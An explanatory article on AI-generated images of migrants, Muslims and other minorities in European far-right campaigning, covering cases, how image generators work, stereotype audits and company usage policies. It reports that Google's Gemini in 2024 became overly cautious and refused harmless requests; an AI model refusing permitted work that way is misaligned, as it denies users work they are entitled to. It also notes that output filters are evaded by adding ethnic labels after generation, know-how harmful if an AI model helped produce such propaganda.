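# AI-generated images of migrants and minorities in political messaging

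## What these images are and how they are made

In early August 2025 Geert Wilders posted a campaign picture on X for the Dutch general election of 29 October. Wilders leads the Party for Freedom (PVV), an anti-Islam party that had won the most seats in parliament two years earlier. The picture joins two women's faces, both generated by AI, according to DutchNews' *Over 2,500 complaints made about Wilders’ “fascist” visuals* (2025). The woman on the left is young, blonde and blue-eyed, with the letters PVV beneath her. The woman on the right is older, frowns and wears a headscarf, and beneath her are the initials of the Dutch Labour Party, PvdA. Wilders wrote, "The choice is yours on 29/10".

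Since 2022, political parties and their supporters, mostly on the far right in Europe, have published many AI-generated pictures of migrants, Muslims, Black people and Roma. They use image generators, which are AI models that produce a picture or video from a written request (the prompt) or alter an existing picture. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) posted its first known AI-generated picture of this kind in August 2022. The pictures often show these people as criminals, invaders or freeloaders, and have led to complaints, rulings on Facebook posts and a criminal trial in the Czech Republic. Such pictures also appear outside Europe. Feitsma and Whitehead (2024) list populist parties in Argentina, New Zealand and the United States that use them, and *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) describes an AI-made mock film poster on the American forum 4chan that ridicules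 Jewish families.

Viewers disagreed about what Wilders' picture showed. The sociologist Niels Spierings told DutchNews that it set young against old and beauty against age, a classic feature of fascist imagery. The Irish Times' *Flood of complaints over Dutch far-right leader’s ‘hateful and racist’ campaign image* (2025) described the right-hand face as darker, while a columnist for the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week wrote that both women are white. The columnist listed about ten possible readings, from criticism of headscarves in public places to plain satire, and argued that prosecuting Wilders would amount to intimidating a political opinion. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, a minister said that free speech covers sharp and hurtful statements and that the courts judge its limits.

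The authorities received about 16,000 reports. Prosecutors considered two offences, insulting a group and incitement to hatred (publicly stirring up hatred, discrimination or violence against a group), and dropped the case in May 2026. They found that the picture could be interpreted in different ways, including as a political message, and said that offensiveness does not decide whether something is a crime, according to NL Times' *Prosecutors drop case against Wilders over controversial election campaign post* (2026). In June, the anti-discrimination service Discriminatie.nl and six other organisations began a procedure to have an appeal court order a prosecution, as Hart van Nederland reported in *Organisaties willen alsnog vervolging Wilders afdwingen om X-post* (2026).

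### From prompt to picture

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of pictures paired with descriptions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, on data from the public internet, partner companies, and its users and trainers, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

OpenAI's older DALL·E models use a method called diffusion. To train a diffusion model, developers add random speckle, or noise, to a captioned picture. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption and estimates which part is noise. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error in that estimate. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights amount to a statistical record of which shapes, colours and surroundings go with which words. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of what the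 model estimates to be noise, often a few dozen times, using the prompt to guide each step.

OpenAI's later generators work more like a chatbot. The company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it. Both methods create a new picture rather than finding an existing photograph.

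A short prompt such as "a cab driver" doesn't specify the driver's age, sex, skin color or clothes, but the picture has to show them all. Some products first pass the prompt to a language model, which rewrites it with more detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives an example in which those three words became a long description of an experienced driver in a vintage taxi, with sunlight on "his weathered face" and a worn leather jacket, although the prompt hadn't specified a man.

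The model fills in whatever is still unspecified using patterns from its training. The result is a default depiction, which is what a generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify a person's looks or surroundings. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a doctor", which may repeatedly produce a man in a white coat. Defaults can even override the prompt. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt asked for a woman mover. *IMPLICIT-Bench* deliberately kept scenes in which Qwen-Image already had a stereotyped default, so its results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

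Viewers cannot tell from a finished political poster which details the prompt specified and which the model filled in. A picture of a dark-skinned man with a knife may come from a prompt that asked for exactly that, or from one that asked for a criminal migrant and left his appearance to the model.

A company that runs the generator on its own servers can stop a picture at several points. OpenAI's system card describes a language model that first reads each request and refuses those that break the company's rules. A second model checks the text and any uploaded picture before the image is generated, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Pictures that pass carry a watermark (a hidden signal that software can detect) and a record of their origin in the file. These checks cover only the prompt and the picture, so a party can make a harmless request for a smiling man with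 a stack of banknotes, then add the word "Syrian" and a headline in an ordinary layout program.

To edit a picture, the user uploads a photograph and describes the change, and the model redraws the photograph while keeping some of its features. This puts real people at risk in a way that inventing a face does not. Mohammed al-Mohammed, a 19-year-old Syrian, helped to overpower a woman who was attacking people with a knife at Hamburg's main station, and a German tabloid photographed him there the next day. Within days, people had used AI to set his photograph against fake backgrounds and to make new pictures in his likeness, which led some internet users to doubt that the event had happened, according to New Lines Magazine's *How AI Became the Far Right’s Newest Weapon Against Refugees*. Under a photo of him, an AfD politician offered him a ticket back to his country.

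None of the company's checks apply to people who run an open-weight model, such as Qwen-Image or Stable Diffusion 3, whose files anyone can download. The monitors run on the company's servers, so people who run the model on their own computers decide whether to filter anything. The downloaded model still has the defaults it learned in training and any gaps the developer left by removing certain pictures from the data. Users can change these too by training the model further on their own pictures.

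Outsiders seldom know which generator made an image, and sometimes they cannot be sure that it was AI-generated at all. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, collected 883 posts for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. They looked for deformed hands, garbled lettering and glossy skin, and ran posts through a detection service. They think the true number of such posts is higher because generators kept improving during the study. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) is more cautious, describing images as "presumed" to come from AI.

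### Dehumanisation and the recurring images

Critics often call these pictures dehumanising. In social psychology, dehumanisation means denying people their full humanness, notably their autonomy, individuality and dignity, as *Animalistic dehumanisation as a social influence strategy* defines it. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes an animalistic form, which treats people as closer to animals, from a mechanistic form, which treats them as machines without warmth. Pictures dehumanise people by showing them as animals, vermin, a disease, an undifferentiated mass or violent by nature. Nazi propaganda compared Jews with rats, and Hutu propaganda in Rwanda compared Tutsis with snakes.

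Researchers also study subtler cases than these, in which people credit another group with fewer of the emotions they think of as human. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* questions whether some of this laboratory work has measured anything more than a liking for one's own group. The charge of dehumanisation is therefore better supported for some pictures than for others. One of the strongest examples in Hiller and Maristany de las Casas's collection is an AI-made music video that shows children, by implication Muslim, practising stabbings, as if killing were in their nature.

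Most of the pictures rely on a few tropes, recurring images that imply a set claim about a group. One is the faceless crowd. *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, gives the example of a TikTok video that the AfD politician Maximilian Krah posted in March 2024. It includes an AI-made picture of an endless stream of migrants on a country path. The migrants are doing nothing wrong, but none of them stands out as an individual.

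Images of knife attackers show one man or a few. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, a picture circulated of bearded men in Islamic dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. Its caption read "We must protect our children!" The Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe* lists it among posts based on false assumptions about the attacker's identity. Images of sexual threat are similar, but the victim is a woman instead of a child. In another of the German music videos, a Muslim man abuses his blonde partner, while the song warns German girls that falling in love with a "Talahon", an insulting word for young Middle Eastern men, will bring them close to death.

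Images of the welfare profiteer portray migrants as greedy. An official AfD account posted a picture of a grinning man with a wad of cash, under a headline about a Syrian who supposedly collected €13,000 a month. The picture is hostile but not dehumanising in the strict sense, because the man is shown with a face, emotions and a motive, though he still stands for a whole nationality.

The occupied landmark needs hardly any people. Silvia Sardone, a politician of Italy's far-right League, shared a video of "Milan in 2050" in April 2025, with Islamic flags on the monuments and churches turned into mosques, according to EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. (EDMO is a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.)

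Wilders' picture belongs to the last type, the contrast with a blond "native" woman or child. Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, used the same contrast in a video that showed AI-made scenes, including a blue-eyed toddler among Christmas lights, while asking viewers whether they remembered how beautiful Germany once was. The image of the toddler is harmless on its own, and the message comes from the neighbouring pictures of threatening dark-skinned men. Alisa Schellenberg, an editor at the newspaper *Die Zeit*, told Connecticut Public (2024) that the blond, straight-backed Germans in a similar AfD advertisement in the state of Brandenburg were almost a translation of the Nazi aesthetic.

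### What is old and what AI added

European parties used similar images long before AI could generate them. For the 2007 Swiss election, the Swiss People's Party put up a poster of three white sheep standing on the national flag, one of them kicking a black sheep off it, above a slogan promising security. Critics said the poster depicted foreigners as animals. The party replied that "black sheep" is an ordinary figure of speech for wrongdoers, and Wilders' supporters made a similar defence eighteen years later. In June 2016, a week before Britain voted on leaving the European Union, Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, unveiled a poster with the words "Breaking point" over a photograph of a long column of refugees. Krah's image of a country path shows almost the same scene.

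The crowds in these images were already familiar from the news. Western coverage of the Syrian war mostly showed refugees in large groups in which no single person stood out. Ahmed al-Kurdi, a Syrian comedian in Germany, complained to New Lines Magazine about photographs taken from above, or of people massed behind gates. An essay in Fair Observer, written when Donald Trump was president-elect, describes politicians using such wide shots. Marine Le Pen, then leader of France's National Front, said that 99 per cent of the people in them were men. Natalia Stanusch of AI Forensics, a non-profit that studies algorithms, found the same material in what French parties generated in 2024. She told New Lines that the pictures were mostly "hyperbole" of what viewers already knew from the media, rather than invented stories. The slogans are sometimes reused too. One widely shared AI picture in the German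 collection bears the slogan "Heimreise statt Einreise!" (roughly, "travel home, don't come in"), which the extreme-right National Democratic Party used in the 2010s.

AI has made these images faster and easier to produce. Feitsma and Whitehead describe the desired picture as "one prompt away", and a detection firm told the Guardian, in an article republished by the Irish Examiner, that the Brandenburg advertisement could have been made within minutes. The AfD has since built a platform called Alternita, which uses commercial models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to produce posts with matching graphics in the party's style. When journalists from the German outlet Correctiv tested it undercover, its output called for "remigration", the far-right term for mass deportation of people of immigrant origin, as Ellerton reports in *Investigation* (2026). Every party could have these tools, so ease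 of production alone does not explain why the far right uses them most. William Allchorn, a researcher at Anglia Ruskin University, attributes the difference to scruples. He told the Guardian that established parties still worry about authenticity and reliability, while the fringe does not.

Generators can also depict scenes for which no photograph exists. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas name migrant crime as the typical case, since photographers are rarely present when a crime happens. Many of the images are plainly artificial. Feitsma and Whitehead call these "shallowfakes" and argue that a label (a visible notice that AI made the picture) will do little against them because they aren't presented as real. But the League has published AI-made faces of people in crime reports and often pixelated them, as a newspaper would to protect someone's privacy. A label would undercut the impression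 that these are real photographs.

These images are cheap to make, but that has not guaranteed them an audience. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas describe AI as a complement to existing strategies, not a "silver bullet". They followed invented far-right "influencers", young women who exist only in AI-generated pictures, and found that their posts rarely drew more than ten comments.

The hardest change to undo may be the loss of an original photograph that can be traced. Reporters could trace the photograph on Farage's poster to the border between Croatia and Slovenia, and say who had taken it and when. A generated crowd has no place or date, and nobody in it can come forward to say where they were going. Opponents can still dispute what the picture implies about migration, but they have to use statistics to counter an image.

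## What image generators draw when a prompt names a group

Since 2022, researchers have audited image generators to find out what they draw by default. They give a generator a fixed set of prompts and classify the images by fixed criteria. Most audits are about gender, skin colour and jobs. Because few use words like "migrant" or "refugee", much of the evidence comes from related prompts about nationality, poverty and crime.

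### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo of the face of" followed by a description, and generated 100 images for each description. None of the descriptions mentioned race or nationality. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces. "An illegal person" produced brown faces, which the researchers link to the American idea of the "illegal" Latin American immigrant.

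Prompts that named a nationality changed the scene as well as the person. An American man's car was shiny and new, while the cars of Ethiopian and Iraqi men were in bad condition. The prompt "an Iraqi man" sometimes produced pictures of war and soldiers.

Bianchi and colleagues chose striking cases because they think vivid examples move people to act more than rates do. The faces they generated are good evidence that a plain prompt can produce a stereotype, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary prompts do so. They did measure rates for occupations, using CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. They computed an average list for each racial category from photographs of people who had stated their own race, then assigned each generated picture to the closest average. This method classed 99 per cent of the generated software developers as white,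 compared with 56 per cent of real software developers in the United States. The researchers call this stereotype amplification, meaning that the image generator exaggerates an imbalance that exists in society.

### How to measure a stereotype

To count stereotypes in generated images, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, started with SeeGULL, an existing collection of nearly 7,000 stereotypes about nationalities. They kept 385 attributes that three annotators all agreed a picture can show, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make fifteen pictures for each of 135 nationalities, with bland prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality.

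Annotators in the United States looked at each picture without knowing which nationality the prompt had named. They also saw a list of the attributes that SeeGULL links to that nationality, mixed with an equal number of random ones, and ticked every attribute they could see in the picture. For Bangladeshis, three annotators judged fifteen pictures, which gave 45 chances to tick "poor". They ticked it about half the time, a likelihood of 0.5. The average likelihood was 0.26 for all the attributes that SeeGULL links to Bangladeshis and 0.03 for the random ones. The ratio before rounding is 7.4, so a stereotyped attribute was about seven times as likely to appear in these pictures as a random one.

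| Nationality in the prompt | Stereotyped attributes | Random attributes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | 0.38 | 0.01 | 27.4 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.26 | 0.03 | 7.4 |
| Somali | 0.24 | 0.07 | 3.7 |
| Pakistani | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Afghan | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Syrian | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Swedish | 0.10 | 0.00 | none |

The average ratio across all nationalities was about three. Swedes and Iraqis have no ratio because annotators ticked no random attributes on pictures of either group. By this measure a generator stereotypes both groups heavily, but the ratio doesn't distinguish mild stereotypes from offensive ones. Jha and colleagues therefore added a second score, based on how offensive people had rated each stereotype. Jordanians and Albanians came out among the most offensively depicted, and Swedes and Danes among the least.

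Although the Syrian ratio is below one, another test in the same paper suggests that the model does draw Syrians stereotypically. Jha and colleagues compared the default pictures of each group with two other sets, one made by adding a stereotyped attribute to the prompt and the other by adding a different attribute. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, including Syrians, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped set. The Syrian pictures had a similarity of 0.93 to that set and 0.87 to the other. The ratio also depends heavily on the wording and on the list of attributes. Jha and colleagues' results list "Nepali" and "Nepal" separately, with ratios of 5.9 and 0.6.

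Scores for individual nationalities are therefore shaky, but the overall pattern is firmer because two quite different tests support it. The pattern applies to a model from 2022, and Jha and colleagues expected it to hold for other models but didn't test this.

### Prompts about crime that name no group

Tests whose prompts describe a crime without specifying the criminal's origin may be more important for political images. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) used two open-weight models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1, to generate about 16,000 images on 160 topics, including jobs, emotions, actions and ideologies. For comparison, they collected 8,000 more from Google's image search with the same prompts. Several people labelled the images using categories close to those of the US census.

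Racial stereotyping was stronger for some prompts than for others. Stable Diffusion and Flux-1 both drew a Middle Eastern person in over 90 per cent of pictures for prompts about a terrorist. In Stable Diffusion's pictures of positive actions, such as studying, 76 per cent of the people were white and 16 per cent Black, compared with 50 and 45 per cent for negative actions, such as fighting. For prompts about personal qualities, about 80 per cent of the people were white whether the quality was good or bad. Flux-1 drew mostly white people for both well-paid and badly paid jobs.

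In *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Models at Scale*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2023) tested whether image generators would depict a stereotyped group even when the prompt didn't name it. They built an agent, a language model that can plan steps and call other software, and had it read five collections of toxic posts and comments, mostly from social media. From each usable post, the agent extracted a description and the group that the post attacked, such as "terrorist" and "Middle Eastern". This produced 4,123 prompts. The generators, mostly popular adaptations of Stable Diffusion, received only the descriptions.

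In an audit by Wang and colleagues, prompts about violence often produced people whom the researchers classed as African, Latino or Muslim. The audit tested for stereotypes of gender, race and religion, and found the heaviest stereotyping for religion. The researchers also gave the 60 most biased prompts to Midjourney, a commercial generator. It produced stereotyped results for 46 of them, and for 20 of those every picture showed the same group. This shows that the problem extends to a commercial product, but because the researchers chose the worst prompts, it doesn't mean that three quarters of Midjourney's pictures are stereotyped.

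Another weakness of the score is that it gives the share of pictures that belong to the largest group, whichever group that is, so twenty pictures of white men would also score 100 per cent. It measures how similar the pictures are, and can indicate stereotyping only when compared with the original post.

A campaigner who asks an older model for "a terrorist" will very probably get a bearded Middle Eastern man. But the campaigner decides whether to publish the image, and can always name the group in the prompt, so the model's default explains a party's images less than it explains careless users' images.

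### Refugees, migrants and nationalities

A few studies have prompted image generators with words from the migration debate. Christopher Hart, a linguist at Lancaster University, generated 144 images from prompts that combined "refugees" or "migrants" with a verb of motion. In *Using Generative AI to Investigate the Multimodal Representation of Refugees and Migrants* (2025), he reports that the most typical result was a large mass of people moving on foot towards the viewer. The verb accounts for the movement, but the crowd's size and direction came from the model. Party posters show the same faceless crowd, and Hart had earlier found that large groups on foot were the most common picture in television news about migration. He also discusses how the images for "refugees" differed from those for "migrants".

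Hart treats the generator as a quick way to find out which pictures the internet associates with a phrase. This works only if the model reproduces its training images faithfully, and it may not. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew a simple hut or a broken structure when prompted for "an African man and his mansion", while a Google image search for the same words returned a man in front of an ornate house. A generated crowd may therefore be more uniform than the pictures online.

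Two further studies are consistent with Hart's result, though neither measures how often it occurs. *From search to imaginary* (Martins-Rodal and López Bolás, 2026) examined how Google's Gemini depicts refugees in a Spanish-speaking setting and concluded that it relies on established imagery. TecScience, a science site of the university Tecnológico de Monterrey, reports that researchers in Mexico gave four generators six concepts about the border with the United States, including "migration", "border wall" and "drug trafficking", and got strikingly similar results despite the products' different styles.

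"Refugee" is a legal status, which the 1951 United Nations convention defines by a well-founded fear of persecution. Neither that fear nor a nationality has a particular look, so an image generator can show either only through signs such as clothes, surroundings and the other people in the picture.

In the largest recent audit of nationality, *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for images of people from 206 countries doing five ordinary things: cooking at home, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. He labelled the 2,060 images by hand for traditional dress and, for the two sports, recorded whether the clothes were impractical.

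People wore traditional dress in 28 per cent of all the pictures, but in 70 per cent of those for countries in the Middle East and North Africa and 65 per cent of those for South Asia. When Gemini drew couples from the Middle East and North Africa cooking, 19 of the 21 pictures showed traditional dress. In 16 per cent of the sports pictures, somebody wore clothes unsuitable for running or football. The newer model did slightly better on traditional dress (26 per cent against 31) but worse on unsuitable sports clothes (18 per cent against 14).

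Alsudais had no figures on what people in each country wear at home, so the audit can't show that 70 per cent is too high for every country in the region. The football and jogging pictures avoid that problem, since few people anywhere run in ceremonial clothes.

He also traced part of the cause to OpenAI's language model, which rewrites each prompt. The company's software interface returns the rewritten version. A request for a Saudi couple cooking became a request for a couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in half of the rewritten prompts that led to pictures of traditional dress, and in 17 per cent of the others. The software that researchers use to check pictures may be another part of the cause. Alsudais had three models score how well each picture matched its prompt. When the prompt named a country, they gave higher scores to pictures with traditional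 dress, so a developer who trusts such scores would reward the stereotype.

Several of the political images in circulation depend on making a person's foreignness visible at a glance, and image generators do this without being told to, as when they draw a Moroccan in a robe. Such a picture is still very different from one of a Moroccan with a knife.

### Asking for the opposite

More specific prompts don't always remove these stereotypes. Bianchi and colleagues found that "a white terrorist" still produced many men with the long beards that Americans associate with the Middle East, and "a white poor person" mostly produced people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt helped with some jobs but barely changed the images of terrorists. Jha and colleagues found the same problem with nationalities. Images of a "rich" Bangladeshi looked very similar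 to those of a "poor" one, whereas rich and poor Swiss people were easy to tell apart.

Newer models follow such requests better, though unevenly. *IMPLICIT-Bench* has 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. For a person sprinting on a track, the three versions are "a person", "a Black person" and "a White person". The researchers made three pictures for each prompt with Qwen-Image, and a second AI model judged what each picture showed.

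With neutral prompts, 52 per cent of pictures showed the stereotype and 5 per cent showed its opposite. Explicitly requesting the opposite raised its share to 48 per cent, but requests for the stereotype succeeded 72 per cent of the time. The gap was widest in scenes whose neutral pictures had all shown the stereotype, where requests for it succeeded 97 per cent of the time and requests for the opposite 54 per cent. Nearly a third of the pictures from those opposite requests still showed the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap.

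Only about a third of the 4,705 candidate scenes leaned towards the stereotype before the researchers selected those with a stereotyped default. They also ran the neutral prompts through OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, which had played no part in the selection, and both averaged above 3 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5. Google's model returned no picture for a fifth of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, so its score leaves out many of the sensitive cases. The gap between the two kinds of request is known only for the two open-weight models. If it holds more widely, an organisation that wants a picture that goes against the stereotype has to work harder than a party that wants one that fits it.

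Developers can also refine prompts before an image is generated. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), this cut stereotypes in clothing from 14.2 to 4.7 per cent across three generators. Stereotypes of race and ethnicity, which were rarer at the start, fell only from 4.9 to 3.4 per cent. When a language model rewrote the neutral prompts of *IMPLICIT-Bench* with a general instruction to avoid stereotypes, the images became less stereotyped, but the share that matched the original prompt fell from 88 to 76 per cent. Overall, the results were slightly worse than with unchanged prompts. Rewriting brought a clear gain only when the language model had information on the specific stereotype the prompt tended to evoke.

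In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some that showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Requests for the American Founding Fathers also produced people of colour. Some users reported that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked, and conservative commentators and Elon Musk accused Google of bias against white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained on Google's blog that developers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than they intended and had refused some harmless requests. In August 2024, Google began to let Gemini generate pictures of people again, at first for paying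 subscribers.

The tuning made sense for an open prompt like "a doctor", but history largely determines what a German soldier in 1943 looked like. Bianchi and colleagues had found the reverse problem, in a milder form, in an early version of DALL·E. OpenAI's safeguards gave its pictures of workers a range of skin tones, but an African man's house still looked more worn than an American's. In both products, the correction worked for the cases that developers had thought of.

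### What would a fair picture look like?

The Gemini episode raises the question of what the generator should have drawn, which many audits skip. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds three answers. Some researchers want every group to appear equally often, whatever the real proportions. Others want pictures to match real statistics, such as the makeup of a country's workforce. Still others ask only that the model produce equally good images and follow prompts equally well for everyone. Smith and colleagues observe that automated audits typically take equal representation as the goal "without a well-justified target". Most audits also don't specify how large a gap must be to count as unfair.

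The choice between equal representation and matching reality matters a great deal for crime. Equal representation would require as many female terrorists as male ones, which is no more accurate than the Gemini soldiers. If the aim is to match reality, a party could defend a generator that draws an immigrant for "a violent criminal" by arguing that it merely reflects police statistics. Testing that claim would require knowing which country and years the statistics cover, and whether they count suspects or convicts. No statistics have a category for "thug". Even an accurate statistic would not justify drawing an immigrant by default. If members of one group committed 40 per cent of some crime, a model that drew that group in nine pictures out of ten would still more than double its share. Bianchi and colleagues could show this kind of exaggeration for software developers because the US government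 publishes the figures.

The third standard avoids the dispute about statistics. If a model follows the prompt "a Black person sprinting" more reliably than "a White person sprinting", it works less well for the second request, whatever the real proportions among sprinters. The gap between the two kinds of request in *IMPLICIT-Bench* is therefore some of the strongest evidence of bias in current open-weight models.

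All of these standards depend on someone deciding which group a generated person belongs to, since there is no real person to ask. Wang and colleagues compared two labelling models with human labels. The better one was right about 80 per cent of the time for most groups, but it did worse on Hindus and labelled some Asian faces as Latino. *IMPLICIT-Bench* used two AI judges, and on the same neutral pictures one found the stereotype in 52 per cent and the other in 37 per cent. They almost never gave opposite answers. The results differed because the second judge much more often decided that a picture showed neither attribute.

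Both judges did poorly at recognising nationality. Even when the prompts explicitly asked for each side of a contrast between nationalities, the judges recognised both sides in 7 per cent of cases or fewer. The researchers warn that a low rate of stereotyping in this category doesn't show that the model avoids stereotypes.

Labellers can recognise Muslims in generated images only by signs such as a headscarf, a beard or a prayer cap, so they record a Muslim man in a T-shirt as having no visible religion. An audit that counts "Muslims" in pictures of violence is therefore counting these signs and misses any Muslim drawn without them. This may make the link between Muslims and violence look stronger than it is.

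Reactions to stereotypes also depend on who is judging. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries rated pictures of their own culture. The Swiss raters found a stereotype in every picture of Switzerland, but none of them objected. Raters elsewhere were less accepting, and one complaint was that the pictures showed only rural, poorer people even when the prompt named Kampala, Uganda's capital. A stereotype score alone would rank the Swiss pictures as worse.

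Few audits use political prompts, but for *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked three generators for pictures of politicians. The women were consistently young, white and thin, and the men were often in their fifties with beards and large chins. Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump". Altogether, the generators failed to produce 40 of the pictures, nearly all from German prompts, and AlgorithmWatch could not find out why. Most of the other audits used English prompts, and several took their stereotypes from American sources, so their figures may not apply to campaigns in German, Italian or Czech.

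None of the audits tested the kind of prompt a campaign office would write, such as asylum seekers queuing outside a benefits office. The audits also leave out Roma almost completely. Porikli and Porikli labelled people as White, Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern or "Other", and Wang and colleagues had no category for Roma either. Jha and colleagues and Alsudais sorted people by nationality, which hides a minority that lives in many countries.

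## What image companies forbid, and whether their products refuse

A campaign that wants a picture of asylum seekers queuing outside a benefits office will usually get it from a company's image generator, and the companies publish rules about what their customers may make. The two kinds of rule that matter for such a picture are bans on hateful content and bans on election campaigning. Of six leading makers of image generators, only Midjourney clearly has both.

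### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on hateful content. The company forbids "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", and lists no protected groups. A poster that portrays Syrians as welfare cheats makes no threat and shows no violence, so it breaks these rules only if a whole nationality can be the target of harassment. The policies mention migration only in a list of fields where customers may not automate important decisions without human review.

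OpenAI is much stricter about elections. It forbids political campaigning, which its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The definition includes pictures, as well as any message that only implies support. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to analyse polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce posts or advertisements, or to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if someone checks each message before it goes out. The ban applies to everyone, not only parties. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

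The help page doesn't specify whether a single poster counts as "scaled". The AfD's Alternita platform, which produces posts with the help of ChatGPT and other models, looks much closer to what OpenAI means.

Google's rules are nearly the opposite. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" but does not ban campaigning. On politics, it forbids only misleading claims about government or democratic processes that are meant to deceive. So Alternita's use of Google's Gemini for campaigning does not in itself break the policy, though a particular post might break the rule on hatred.

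Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are more detailed. Gemini should not produce anything that dehumanises people, or argues for discriminating against them, because of a "legally protected characteristic". It also should not suggest that protected groups are less than human, for example through "malicious comparisons to animals" or by presenting them as "fundamentally evil". This is close to the psychologists' definition of dehumanisation. But Google doesn't specify whose laws decide which characteristics are protected. Anti-discrimination laws generally protect race, religion and national origin, and often leave out immigration status. An attack on Syrians therefore falls under the guidelines more clearly than an attack on "illegal migrants", even if the two pictures are identical.

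Midjourney, a small American company known for its artistic images, has the broadest rule. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid anything that people could see as racist or "in some way derogatory to a community", whatever the user intended. They also forbid images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". Read literally, they would rule out many newspaper cartoons, because they make no exception for satire and specifically ban offensive or inflammatory images of public figures.

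xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Its policy, in force since 14 August, has no clause on hatred, protected groups or campaigning. Users may not defame a person, promote serious harm to human life or put real people into sexual images, and they may not make anything that is illegal where the law applies to them. For a picture of migrants, then, national law sets the limit.

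The makers of open-weight models also have rules, although they cannot filter what people do on their own computers. The *Usage Policy* (2026) of Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, bans content for "political campaigning, electoral advertising, or voter suppression". It has no clause on hateful images, but it forbids harassing others and unlawful discrimination in fields such as jobs and housing. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers Stable Diffusion, forbids "hateful content based on protected attributes". It also bans content that may disrupt democratic or judicial processes, but it does not ban campaigning.

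| Company | Groups named in the rule on hatred | Migrants or immigration status | Campaign material | Satire, criticism, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None; the rule covers only "hate-based violence" | No mention as a protected group | Ban on "scaled" messaging | No general exception; approval for selected partners case by case |
| Google | Groups with a "legally protected characteristic" | No mention; depends on the law | No ban, unless deceptive | Exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic uses |
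| Midjourney | Any "community" | No mention, but the wording is broad enough | Ban | No exception |
| SpaceXSI | None | Only through national law | No ban | No separate rule |
| Black Forest Labs | None | No mention | Ban | No exception |
| Stability AI | Groups with "protected attributes", not listed | No mention | No ban, unless it disrupts democratic processes | No exception |

The companies' rules would treat Wilders' picture of the two women differently. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs would forbid it, whatever it showed, because it was campaign material. OpenAI's decision would depend on whether one picture can be "scaled". Google would have to decide whether a frowning older woman in a headscarf suggests that Muslims are inferior, which Dutch viewers disagreed about. xAI would leave the question to Dutch law, and Dutch prosecutors dropped the case.

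One big advantage of a ban on campaigning over a ban on hatred is that nobody has to judge whether a picture is hateful. The ban covers a poster of a knife attacker and a poster of a smiling Green candidate alike. Its main drawback is that it also bars a refugee charity from using these products to make pictures for a campaign against a deportation referendum.

Stability AI applies its policy to people who run its models themselves, and Black Forest Labs extends its own to modified versions of FLUX. These rules are hard to enforce. The penalty Stability AI names is loss of access to its products and services, which has little effect on someone who already has the model files. The company would also have to find out who made the picture, which outsiders can seldom do.

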